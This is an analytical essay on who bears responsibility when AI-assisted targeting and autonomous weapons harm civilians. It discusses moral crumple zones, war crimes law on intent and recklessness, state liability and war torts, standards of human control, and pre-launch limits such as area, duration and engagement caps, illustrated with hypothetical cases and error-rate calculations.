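The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure of the wider system. Blaming the operator protects the manufacturer and the organisation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. As Longo describes it, the person nearest the machine is blamed even though the failure came from the way many people and machines were working together.

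A crumple zone is the reverse of a responsibility gap, because people blame someone who had too little knowledge or control to deserve it. It may look like successful accountability from outside, because an inquiry has named someone.

An organisation that tries to close a responsibility gap by requiring a person to approve every strike can create a crumple zone if it then holds that person responsible for what they approved. Longo cites Ben Green's 2022 argument that such requirements may encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to front-line staff. Sparrow had already written in 2007 that it would be unfair to hold commanders responsible for weapons they could not control. Filler worries that senior leaders in particular can plead that they knew too little and leave their subordinates to take the blame.

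Yet neither the *Vincennes* inquiry nor the British inquiry into the Tornado put all the blame on the crew. Armed forces have reasons to protect their own people, and the families of the airliner's passengers might well have thought too few people took the blame. How an inquiry assigns blame seems to depend at least as much on who conducts it as on how the machine works.

### A reviewer with thirty seconds

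In February 2026, Nicholas Carroll published a hypothetical case on The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence. In it, an operator short of time trusts a system's high confidence and authorises a strike on the wrong building. Carroll asks whether the fault lies with the operator, the developers, the commander or nobody. His description is too brief to answer that, but more detail would make the case easier to judge.

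Suppose a commander orders one reviewer to clear 960 target nominations in an eight-hour shift, which allows 30 seconds for each. In the developer's tests, the software labelled 30 out of 100 old army trucks in civilian use as military. The developer included this result in a technical report to the procurement office, where an official filed the report and told no one in the field. The reviewer sees a blurred truck labelled "military" with a score of 92 per cent, looks at it for 30 seconds and approves a strike that kills twelve civilians.

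| Person | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | That labels are sometimes wrong, but not that this type of truck was a problem | This one approval |
| Commander | How little time each review would get; the test results, by asking for them | The pace, the number of reviewers and which targets needed longer |
| Developer | The weakness and how often it appeared | The model, or a warning on the reviewer's screen |
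| Procurement official | The weakness, and that units were using the software | Whether the warning reached the unit |

The reviewer had the last chance to prevent the deaths and is the obvious candidate for the crumple zone. Longo cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The reviewer could reject the nomination and meant well, but did not know about the weakness and may have had little self-control seven hours into the shift. It would be harsh to blame the reviewer much. That judgement would change if bedding had been plainly visible on the roof, or if the reviewer had stopped looking at the pictures altogether.

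The commander didn't know about the weakness either, but knew that 960 nominations were far too many for one person and could have asked how the software had performed in tests. Whether the pace was wrong depends on why the commander set it. A slower pace might have led to more deaths than it prevented if an enemy offensive was hours away, but that wouldn't excuse a commander whose aim was to report an impressive number of strikes.

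On Sparrow's account, developers who disclose a limitation pass responsibility to the user. That seems too generous to the developer here, because the disclosure never reached anyone who used the software. If the developer had reason to expect that, adding an on-screen warning would have taken little effort.

The official could have prevented the deaths most easily. Suppose 40 of the 960 nominations were old army trucks. A reviewer who had been warned could have spent five minutes on each of those and about 18 seconds on every other target without slowing the shift. If passing on test results was the official's job, the official bears a large share of the blame. If it was nobody's job, the fault lies with whoever ran the office without assigning it.

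The philosopher Maureen Sie, whose work Longo draws on, distinguishes people who were overloaded or not competent, people who culpably broke a norm, and people who reasonably disagree about what the norm should be. An inquiry could find that the reviewer was overloaded and that the official culpably broke a norm. People may reasonably disagree about the pace the commander chose. Each finding calls for a different response, such as more staff, a disciplinary hearing or a new rule on minimum review times.

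This case contains no gap of the kind Matthias describes, because people could have foreseen and prevented the harm. The developer and the official knew about the weakness, but nobody had made sure that this knowledge reached the reviewer, who controlled the approval. Filler goes too far in claiming that every accountability gap is like this, the result of a deliberate or negligent choice by an institution. If the software had failed in a way that careful tests could not reveal, and the pace had left ample time for review, there might have been nobody to blame. But a gap of that sort is likely to be short-lived, because once investigators have found the cause, anyone who ignores it can be at fault for the next strike.

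### How people blame, and how responsible they feel

Experiments suggest that people's blame doesn't reliably follow this reasoning. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. The crumple zone idea predicts this result, and both human and machine have usually erred when a reviewer approves a wrong nomination. But the participants were judging road accidents, and a military inquiry has more evidence and more time than they did.

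*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), by Salatino and colleagues, reports an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when an AI advised them than when they decided alone, whether the AI tended to recommend attacks or restraint. If the same happens in a targeting cell, AI advice may weaken the reviewer's sense of responsibility, which the organisation is relying on.

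Drone operators may suffer remorse even when they broke no rule and nobody has assigned them responsibility. Longo reviews research on remote operators and concludes that distance doesn't reliably protect them, since hours of detailed video can make them feel close to the people they watch. This need not contradict the cadets' answers, because a cadet gives a rating minutes after a simulated strike, while a drone operator may live for years with the memory of a real one. For an armed force, whether an operator feels guilty is therefore poor evidence of whether they deserve blame.

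### Assigning responsibility in advance

Much of the difficulty in the truck case could have been avoided if each person had known beforehand what they would be accountable for. Carroll, in The Forge, wants armed forces to name who validates an AI system, who approves its use, who monitors it and who acts on its output. He also wants commanders to treat questions about the machine's output as good leadership, not insubordination. Either measure might have got the test report to the unit.

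Filler argues that as machines become too fast for anyone to interrupt, responsibility moves back to the planning stage, when the commander sets the targets and limits. In his view, a commander who authorises attacks on certain kinds of object within those limits delegates their execution but remains responsible for them. He compares this to the US Navy, where a captain is held responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin.

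The comparison is useful because the Navy may relieve the captain of command without treating her as though she had steered the ship into the other vessel. People can accept a post knowing they will answer for things beyond their immediate control, and can lose it if those things go badly. Assigning this kind of responsibility can close the accountability gaps without treating the post-holder as guilty of killing anyone. Criminal guilt is a separate question that usually depends on the person's state of mind.

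The most detailed recent proposal puts the responsible person much closer to the machine. Wood suggests that soldiers should see themselves as "handlers" of opaque AI systems rather than users, on the model of combat dog handlers. A dog's mind is also opaque, and the dog sometimes disobeys, but its handler is still responsible for what it does because the handler's job is to judge when to take off the muzzle. In Wood's view, this is reasonable because the handler is familiar with the dog, not because the handler can explain its behaviour.

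A force introducing a new system would therefore bring in handlers while engineers were still training the model. The handlers would learn what data went into it and try to trick or break it. In the field, they could refuse a strike they judged unlawful or too dangerous, even if an officer had ordered them to use the system. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have some say in retraining. In the truck case, a handler who had spent weeks trying to fool the software might well have discovered its trouble with old army trucks, even without the official's report.

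Wood presents the idea as a sketch and discusses several ways in which machines differ from dogs. A mistake in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, whereas a frightened dog affects only its own patrol. Attachment is another risk, because soldiers may endanger themselves to save a machine that is meant to be expendable. Wood repeats a story about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. One remedy might be for the handler to bond with the software, which could survive the loss of any particular drone.

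The proposal suits a small team with a few armed robots better than a system like Maven, which has too many users for all of them to help train its models. An update can also change software overnight, and a handler who relies on instincts about the old version may misjudge the new one. The reviewer in the truck case had 960 nominations to clear, whereas a dog handler watches one animal.

An armed force might also call its soldiers "handlers" without involving them in training the system, giving them time to judge it or leaving them really free to refuse. They would then be in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for harm they had little power to prevent. Wood's proposal makes it fair to hold handlers responsible only because it gives them knowledge and a veto. A force that wanted to show it had given them both could publish how often its handlers refused a strike and what happened to their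 careers afterwards.

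## War crimes law and harm that nobody intended

An armed force can relieve a commander over a bad strike without showing that the commander meant any harm. To convict the commander of a war crime, however, a prosecutor must prove both what the commander did and what they intended or knew at the time. Autonomous weapons make intent or knowledge much harder to prove, because a commander may launch one without knowing what it will hit.

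### What a prosecutor must prove

The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. The crime is directing the attack, so a commander who orders a missile fired at a bus full of civilians can commit it even if the missile misses. It is a separate crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage.

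Article 30 defines the mental element as intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Much of the argument is about the word "will". In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the court's judges read Article 30 as excluding recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the judges also excluded *dolus eventualis*, the civil-law term for foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it. Lawyers still disagree about whether that second exclusion is right.

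Article 85 of Additional Protocol I covers attacks made "wilfully". The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) interpreted that word when it tried General Stanislav Galić, whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. In *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence, the failure to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The tribunal's appeal judges agreed, in a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces. The protocol is narrower than the Rome Statute in one respect, because it requires the attack to cause death or serious injury.

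The two treaties can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same attack. An attack can also violate IHL without being a crime under either treaty. As Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike*, not every violation of the law of war is a war crime.

### One bus and four commanders

In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the legal researcher Marta Bo imagines an autonomous weapon that is meant to attack a tank but hits a bus full of civilians. Suppose a commander launches it over a marked area for two hours, and it kills 30 passengers. Only the commander's knowledge differs between the rows of the table.

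| What the commander knew | Rome Statute, on the *Katanga* reading | Additional Protocol I, on the *Galić* reading |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon would hit the bus | Crime | Crime |
| It had mistaken a bus for a tank in 1 test out of 50 | Probably no crime | Crime if launching it was reckless |
| Nobody had tested it | No crime without proof of intent and knowledge | Crime only if the commander saw the danger and ignored it |
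| Nothing that suggested a danger | No crime | No crime |

The commander in the first row may want to destroy only tanks, but knows that the bus is coming and that the weapon will mistake it for a tank. Bo treats this near-certainty as enough under both treaties. Proving that the commander knew could still be difficult. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, points out that even programmers cannot precisely predict what a system that learns from data will do. A commander who wanted to kill civilians might therefore choose such a weapon and claim that nobody could have known what it would do.

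A failure in 1 test out of 50 suggests a 2 per cent risk in each attack, so a commander who orders one attack is far from knowing that it will hit a bus. If the risks are independent, the chance of hitting at least one bus rises to 87 per cent over 100 attacks and 98 per cent over 200, so a commander who orders 200 attacks can be almost certain that a bus will be hit. Ordering them probably still isn't the crime of attacking civilians, because expecting an occasional error is different from directing attacks at civilians. If the law treated the two as the same, almost any artillery officer in a long war would be guilty of the crime.

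Under the protocol, the commander must have had a good enough reason to take the risk. The risk would be hard to justify if they could have waited until the last bus had gone, and easier to justify if enemy tanks were about to overrun a town. The *Galić* judges also required proof that the attacker knew the victims were civilians or, in cases of doubt, that no reasonable person could have believed they were combatants. They were thinking of gunners and snipers with a target in front of them. It is unclear how a court would apply this test to someone who launched a weapon an hour earlier and never saw the bus.

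A prosecutor might instead argue that the attack was indiscriminate, meaning that it struck military and civilian objects without distinction. Bo notes that neither treaty makes this a separate war crime, but both the ICTY and the International Criminal Court have treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. This argument would be strong against a weapon that hit buses as often as tanks, but much weaker against one that gets 49 out of 50 targets right.

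### Skipped tests and the Minab school

If an engineer had warned that the software confused large vehicles, and the commander cancelled the tests to avoid seeing the results, a court could infer that the commander knew of the danger and accepted it. A commander who skipped the tests because they wrongly assumed another office had done them was negligent, and negligence is not enough under either treaty.

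Lawyers are having a similar argument about the strike on the school in Minab. People approved the target but apparently failed to check what the building was. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, says the strike appears to have broken the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects, but was a war crime only if someone intentionally directed it at them with the required knowledge. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that it may be criminal if it resulted from recklessness.

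The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but says that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. It finds the failure at Minab so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny that they intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

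That inference seems too quick, because some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. People who believe that software is checking the records have not consciously accepted the risk that the records are wrong. They may have been badly negligent, and automation bias typically produces that kind of mistake.

Negligence can still be an offence under a country's own military law. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) suggests Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, under which a prosecutor would have to prove that someone had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that they meant to hit a school. This route is also more realistic than a trial at the International Criminal Court, because neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute. Iran could, however, accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration.

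The commander in the last row had no warning. Article 32 of the Rome Statute excludes criminal responsibility when a mistake of fact negates the required mental element, as a sincere belief that the weapon would attack only tanks would. In *War torts*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016) expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations of IHL without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She says that no one can or should be held criminally liable in such cases.

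### Failing to stop the attack

An operator supervising an autonomous weapon might see on video that it has targeted a bus and do nothing. War crimes treaties mostly describe actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack, so a prosecutor would first have to show that doing nothing can count as such an action.

Bo finds responsibility for omissions easier to establish under Additional Protocol I than under the Rome Statute. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act, and international humanitarian law requires attackers to suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The Rome Statute has no equivalent general rule. Its drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies.

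The operator must also have been able to stop the attack. An operator who wanted the passengers on the bus dead could be guilty if they had a working abort button and a full minute to use it. With only three seconds, even an operator who recognised the bus might not have had time to stop the attack.

### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders can be guilty of crimes that forces under their effective control committed because the commanders failed to control them properly. The commander must have known about the crime or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or refer it for investigation.

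"Should have known" is a much lower standard than Article 30 sets for a person's own crimes, so it appeals to anyone who wants to convict the commander who skipped the tests. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that judges treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that commanders would answer for them much as they do for soldiers. Developers, procurement officers and others in an extended chain of decision-makers could be held responsible in the same way, because the proposal would count them as commanders too.

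Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, had already raised two strong objections to this kind of proposal. One is that commanding soldiers differs from controlling a weapon, because soldiers take orders, learn the law and fear punishment. Supporters of the analogy answer that a commander can also withdraw an autonomous weapon or confine it to a certain area, but Spadaro replies that this is true of every weapon.

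The more damaging objection is that command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a complete crime, including its mental element. The weapon that hit the bus had no intent or knowledge in the legal sense, so it committed no crime that its commander could have failed to prevent. Treating the weapon's human operator as the subordinate doesn't solve this if the operator mistook the bus for a tank.

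The doctrine does apply if the operator recognised the bus and deliberately let the attack continue, provided the court accepts that a failure to act can be a crime. A commander who should have known that this operator wanted to kill civilians could then be guilty too. In that case the autonomous weapon adds little to the legal problem, because a human subordinate is guilty.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the doctrine, which would avoid a new treaty. But Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Lawyers could argue over whether this rule covers command responsibility, but calling a machine a subordinate looks very much like an analogy. Treating a procurement official who has never spoken to the unit as its commander would also stretch the idea of control.

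### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for unintended harm even if every commander is innocent. A claimant generally has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breached one of the state's obligations, but does not have to prove a guilty mind. The Rome Statute expressly leaves the responsibility of states unaffected.

Attribution should be simple when a state's own soldiers launch the weapon, because the launch is an act of its armed forces and counts as the state's own, whatever the weapon does afterwards. Breach is harder to establish, because some obligations depend on what the attacker could have known. A state whose commander launched an untested weapon near a bus route has very probably failed to take feasible precautions. But if the tests were thorough and nobody could have foreseen the weapon's error, the state can argue that it broke no rule.

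If that argument succeeds, the passengers' families are owed nothing. Crootof's later *War Torts* article (2022) calls this a "built-in accountability gap". States must make reparations for unlawful acts, but nobody is liable for lawful, unintended harm, however many civilians die.

Families with a good claim also face practical obstacles, because the attacking state holds the test results, the weapon's settings and the sensor logs. Relatives may be able to use fragments to show which missile hit the bus, but not whether anyone had tested the software.

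Immunity also generally prevents courts in one country from hearing claims against another country over what its armed forces did in war. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for Nazi war crimes. *Tort Liability in Warfare* describes states' immunity from such claims as nearly blanket, and argues that the policy reasons behind it do not justify it.

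*Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) proposes letting civilians sue under ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm.

The families also have no international court to go to. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have consented. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls compensation under the law of war "depersonalized", because the law does not give the injured person standing to claim it. Families therefore depend on their government to take up the case and pass on any money. Iran sued the United States over Iran Air 655, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families without admitting legal liability.

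### Is it enough that a person decided to deploy the weapon?

The United States argues that existing law is sufficient. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) summarises the position American diplomats have taken in Geneva, where states are also negotiating over accountability. The American view is that accountability cannot pass to machines and stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapon. This fits Filler's argument that the law has never required weapons to have intentions.

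This reply is right that there is always somebody to investigate, because people build, buy and switch on every autonomous weapon. But deploying a weapon proves only that the commander meant to deploy it. Article 30 also requires intent or knowledge about the consequences, and three of the four commanders in the bus example may have had neither. The reply therefore supports state responsibility and military discipline better than it supports liability for war crimes.

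Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, defends autonomous weapons. He thinks critics overstate the accountability gap, and that these weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants better than people do. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) responds that armed forces mostly use AI in human-machine teams, so comparing a person with a weapon is the wrong comparison. In a team, the error may come from how the person and the machine work together.

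### A recklessness standard and a duty to investigate

The most direct change would be to let the International Criminal Court convict people for recklessness, as the ICTY's reading of Additional Protocol I already allows. The commander who knew about the 1 test in 50 could then be convicted, and commanders would have a reason to take test results seriously.

A recklessness standard could also give commanders a reason not to ask for results. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so a commander who never sees the results is safer from prosecution than one who reads them, unless a court finds that the commander deliberately avoided them. The Asser Institute's *New publication*, which summarises an article by Bo, adds that even *dolus eventualis* would often be impossible to prove in human-machine teams, because working with the machine changes what people notice and understand. A negligence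 standard would cover more cases, but it would put honest mistakes made under fire in the same category as deliberate attacks on civilians.

Commanders must already refer suspected crimes by their troops for investigation, but when an autonomous weapon hits a bus there may be no crime to suspect. A duty to investigate every unexplained attack would cover such cases. *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes that designers build autonomous weapons so that commanders can effectively investigate why one did something unexpected. That would probably mean keeping the sensor data and a record of the software version.

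An investigation also informs later commanders. Before the weapon first hit a bus, nobody may have had reason to expect the error. Once investigators have found that the weapon confuses buses with tanks, a commander who launches the same version near a bus route is knowingly taking a risk. The duty to investigate would be much less effective if the armed force could keep the findings to itself, as the Pentagon has so far done with its report on Minab.

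### War torts

In 2016 Crootof proposed "war torts" to hold states responsible for serious violations of international humanitarian law by autonomous weapons. Her 2022 version covers any weapon and would make states pay for both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict that harm civilians. The proposal is meant more to compensate families than to punish commanders, and war crimes trials would continue alongside it.

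In the bus example, the state would pay in all four rows of the table. The families would have to prove the harm and who caused it, but not what anyone knew. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) adds that states already set up special bodies for particular conflicts, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, but these help only specific, politically popular groups of victims. She also discusses what a permanent system would have to settle, including how serious the harm must be, what standard of liability to use and which defences to allow.

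The payments could also make weapons safer. Suppose a state owes $300,000 for each civilian it kills. A weapon that kills two civilians in every hundred strikes costs an extra $6,000 per strike, and a human crew that kills five costs an extra $15,000. The state has a financial reason to choose the safer option and keep improving it, even if no court could convict anyone. For a rich country, though, $6,000 is a small addition to the price of a missile.

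In *Avoid or compensate?*, Ronen warns that liability without fault is likely to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. For example, a defender could park its tanks beside a bus station, knowing that the attacker would have to pay for every passenger it killed. A legal defence that reduced the payment in such cases might deal with this, but the victims' families would then lose money because of what their own side's army had done.

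The larger difficulty is getting states to agree. States with the most autonomous weapons would expect to pay the most, and the United States already opposes new binding rules on these weapons. Even with an agreement, the families would have to prove whose weapon hit the bus, which could be difficult if both armies were flying the same model of drone.

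## Limits on what an autonomous weapon may do

Trials and compensation come after a weapon has hit the bus. Preventing the attack requires limiting the weapon before it leaves, because nobody chooses its targets after that. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty that imposes such limits. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), existing law requires a commander who activates an autonomous weapon to ensure that every strike it could make will be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The commander must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

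Nobody could assess all the possible strikes by a weapon free to attack anything in a whole province for a week. Each limit rules out some of them, until few enough are left for a person to assess. States disagree about how much human involvement to require and which of three competing phrases to use for it.

### Three standards of human involvement

In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". British ministers had promised that people would always control the operation of weapons. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the defence ministry described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war.

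Article 36 set three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and the reason for proposing any specific target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Setting the mission's parameters is not enough, and neither is pressing a button when a computer prompts it, as Article 36 (2015) explained in a briefing for members of parliament. The reviewer who had 30 seconds for each nomination was in the loop, but that review would not meet these requirements.

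The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, often shortened to "meaningful human control". Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, noted that different groups were using the term differently. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asks in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* whether people should control weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. A navy that can switch a weapon off might claim to control the system, even if nobody considers any single attack.

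The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately vague, and the right level can differ even between functions of one weapon. According to the Lieber Institute, US diplomats rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Such flexibility allows a standard to cover any weapon but makes violations hard to identify.

The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS combines the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is needed to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. The text lists measures that states "should" take to achieve this. Turkey said, in a United Nations transcript, that such wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some observers wanted stronger wording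 that would require people always to retain judgement and control.

The table applies the standards to three weapons. Most entries are inferences from the wording, and a government could dispute them.

| Weapon | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Context-appropriate human judgement and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Permitted if the crew understand what triggers it and control when and where it is on | Permitted, with little human input in real time | Permitted within a set perimeter and with a way to switch it off |
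| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Permitted for a short flight over an area the operator has studied, but not for days of searching | Permitted if the commander's judgement suits the mission | Permitted with limits on area, duration and number of attacks |
| Drone that hunts people | Almost certainly not permitted, because nobody considers the individual before the attack | Not ruled out | Not expressly banned, but states "should" restrict use to "military objects" |

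All three standards allow the ship's gun, although it fires without human approval. They differ most over the drone that hunts people. Whether they allow the radar-hunting munition depends on the details. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several target objects, but says control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target and its surroundings.

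#### Human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", which applies mission command to machines. They take human control to mean that an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. They find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous machines and then restrict their autonomy.

The term "meaningful human command" has been credited to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who borrowed the idea from medicine. Patients can write an advance care directive listing the treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. Similarly, a commander would approve in advance a set of bounded actions for a range of scenarios. But a directive helps only in situations its writer foresaw, and many situations in battle are unforeseen.

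For the three weapons in the table, human command would probably permit about as much as the American standard, since the commander decides how much to delegate. Limits are still necessary under human command, because an order to "stop the brigade's supplies" gives a drone no usable boundary until someone turns it into a type of target, an area and a deadline.

### Limits set before launch

The expert group's December 2025 text contains most of the concrete limits under discussion, though negotiators later dropped some of its wording.

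A limit on target type confines the weapon to objects that match a profile, such as the signal of one kind of air-defence radar. In the ICRC's examples, a weapon that responds to a military submarine's signature is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that responds to the utility trucks soldiers use could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The limit can fail because sensors measure physical features, not legal status. A farmer's old army truck may match the profile, and so may an enemy radar on a hospital roof, where an attack could kill the patients.

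A limit on area keeps the weapon away from places that the commander has not checked. It can fail if false navigation signals cause the weapon's software to calculate a position inside the perimeter while the weapon is flying over a village outside it. The limit also does not protect civilians who enter the area after launch.

Limiting how long a weapon may operate reduces the risk that the commander's assessment will be out of date by the time of the attack. For example, a bus that is a lawful target at noon because it is carrying soldiers to the front may be carrying schoolchildren at four. Even a short limit leaves some risk, because a family can arrive within ten minutes. A force could also get around a two-hour limit by launching 24 weapons in succession without looking at the area again.

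A limit on the number of engagements restricts how often a weapon can repeat an error. A weapon that has mistaken one bus for a tank may well do the same with the next bus of that model. The limit also makes proportionality easier to judge. In the ICRC's view, a commander may consider the military advantage of several strikes together only if the strikes are related, for example because they aim to destroy one air-defence network. Otherwise each strike needs its own justification. However, the limit cannot prevent the first mistake, and a limit on each weapon does little to restrict a force that launches 100 single-shot drones.

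### Forty civilian vehicles an hour

Suppose an autonomous weapon circles over an area looking for military trucks. Forty civilian vehicles enter every hour, and the weapon has a 0.001 chance of mistaking each one for a target and attacking it. If *r* is the number of vehicles per hour, *p* the chance of a mistake for each vehicle and *T* the number of hours, then

expected mistakes = *rpT*

chance of at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*rT*)

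The last column of the table shows what happens if the weapon can attack only once and no real targets appear.

| Hours active | Civilian vehicles | Expected mistakes, no cap | Chance of at least one | Expected mistakes, cap of one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 0.08 |
| 12 | 480 | 0.48 | 38% | 0.38 |
| 48 | 1,920 | 1.92 | 85% | 0.85 |

The software is equally accurate in every row. A weapon that correctly identifies 999 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles will still probably attack at least one if it stays active for two days.

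When no real targets are present, the cap does not change the chance of at least one mistake. Over two hours, it barely changes the expected number of mistakes, because a second mistake is very unlikely. Over 48 hours, it cuts the expected number by more than half.

A cap is much more useful where the enemy is present. Suppose real military trucks also arrive at random, one an hour on average, and the weapon always recognises them. With a cap of one attack, it will usually attack a real truck within the first hour or two, so the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle falls from 85 per cent to about 4 per cent. However, it will also destroy only one enemy truck instead of about 48.

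These figures hold only if traffic is constant, the chance of a mistake is the same for every vehicle, and mistakes are independent. None of these conditions is likely in a war. If a nearby town empties and 400 vehicles an hour use the road, the chance of a mistake within two hours rises from 7.7 to 55 per cent. A commander might foresee the evacuation but could not update a weapon that is out of contact.

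Mistakes also tend to share a cause. Suppose the software works perfectly on nine days out of ten, but on hazy days it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a target. The average error rate is still 0.001 per civilian vehicle, and the chance of a mistake during a two-hour flight on a randomly chosen day falls to 5.5 per cent. But if the haze lasts for 48 hours, the weapon can be expected to attack about 19 civilian vehicles. A cap of one attack would reduce that to one, so caps matter most when a weapon has a fault that nobody has discovered. The 0.001 figure would have to come from tests, and tests held only in clear weather would miss the problem.

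The surest way to reduce the risk is to use the weapon only where no civilian vehicles enter the area, because when *r* is zero, the expected number of such mistakes is zero however long the weapon flies. The ICRC therefore wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Under the expert group's weaker December 2025 text, states should limit a weapon to a defined perimeter "to minimize the likelihood of harm to civilians".

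### Limits on the weapon after launch

The GGE on LAWS text also includes a measure to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Otherwise, a weapon sent to find tanks might learn from its first few attacks that anything with tracks is a target, and start hitting bulldozers. The word "significantly" is open to interpretation, since many small changes can add up to a large one. The measure also doesn't cover a fixed program that behaves differently in new surroundings. Swarms are a particular problem because each drone may follow its original rules while the group does something nobody predicted.

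Timely deactivation lets an operator stop an attack after a ceasefire, a surrender or an obvious mistake. It requires a working link and an operator who notices the need to stop in time and is willing to overrule the machine. An enemy could also hack the command channel. A force can test how fast the weapon obeys an abort signal, but the time a tired operator needs to decide to send one may matter more.

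A self-destruct mechanism is for weapons that nobody can reach. It prevents a lost munition from continuing to search for targets after the battle, or from lying in a field until someone picks it up. States imposed a similar requirement in 1907, when they agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. The treaty that bans cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, but only if each submunition has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Such mechanisms sometimes fail. If 2 per cent fail, 1,000 unused munitions leave 20 live ones behind. A munition that blows itself up over a street can also kill people, so the ICRC accepts self-neutralisation, which disables the weapon, as an alternative.

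The ICRC wants people to be able to monitor and deactivate autonomous weapons. Where they can't, it requires the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup self-deactivation feature. The expert group's text joins these measures with "and/or", which would let a state choose a timer even where a radio link to an operator was practical.

An understandable interface reduces the risk that an operator misreads correct data, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when their displays made altitude hard to follow. But a clear display can make a wrong label more convincing. It also doesn't have room for every doubt, so designers have to decide which ones to show.

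### Weapons triggered by people

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding two rules to the expert group's draft of July 2026. Both go beyond these general limits. One would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people.

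The main argument for this ban is that a person's legal status depends on conduct and intention, and can change within seconds. A soldier who is firing is a lawful target, but becomes protected when knocked unconscious or surrendering. To a sensor, someone laying down a rifle and raising their hands may look much like someone preparing to shoulder it. Countries also disagree about what signals mean. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate.

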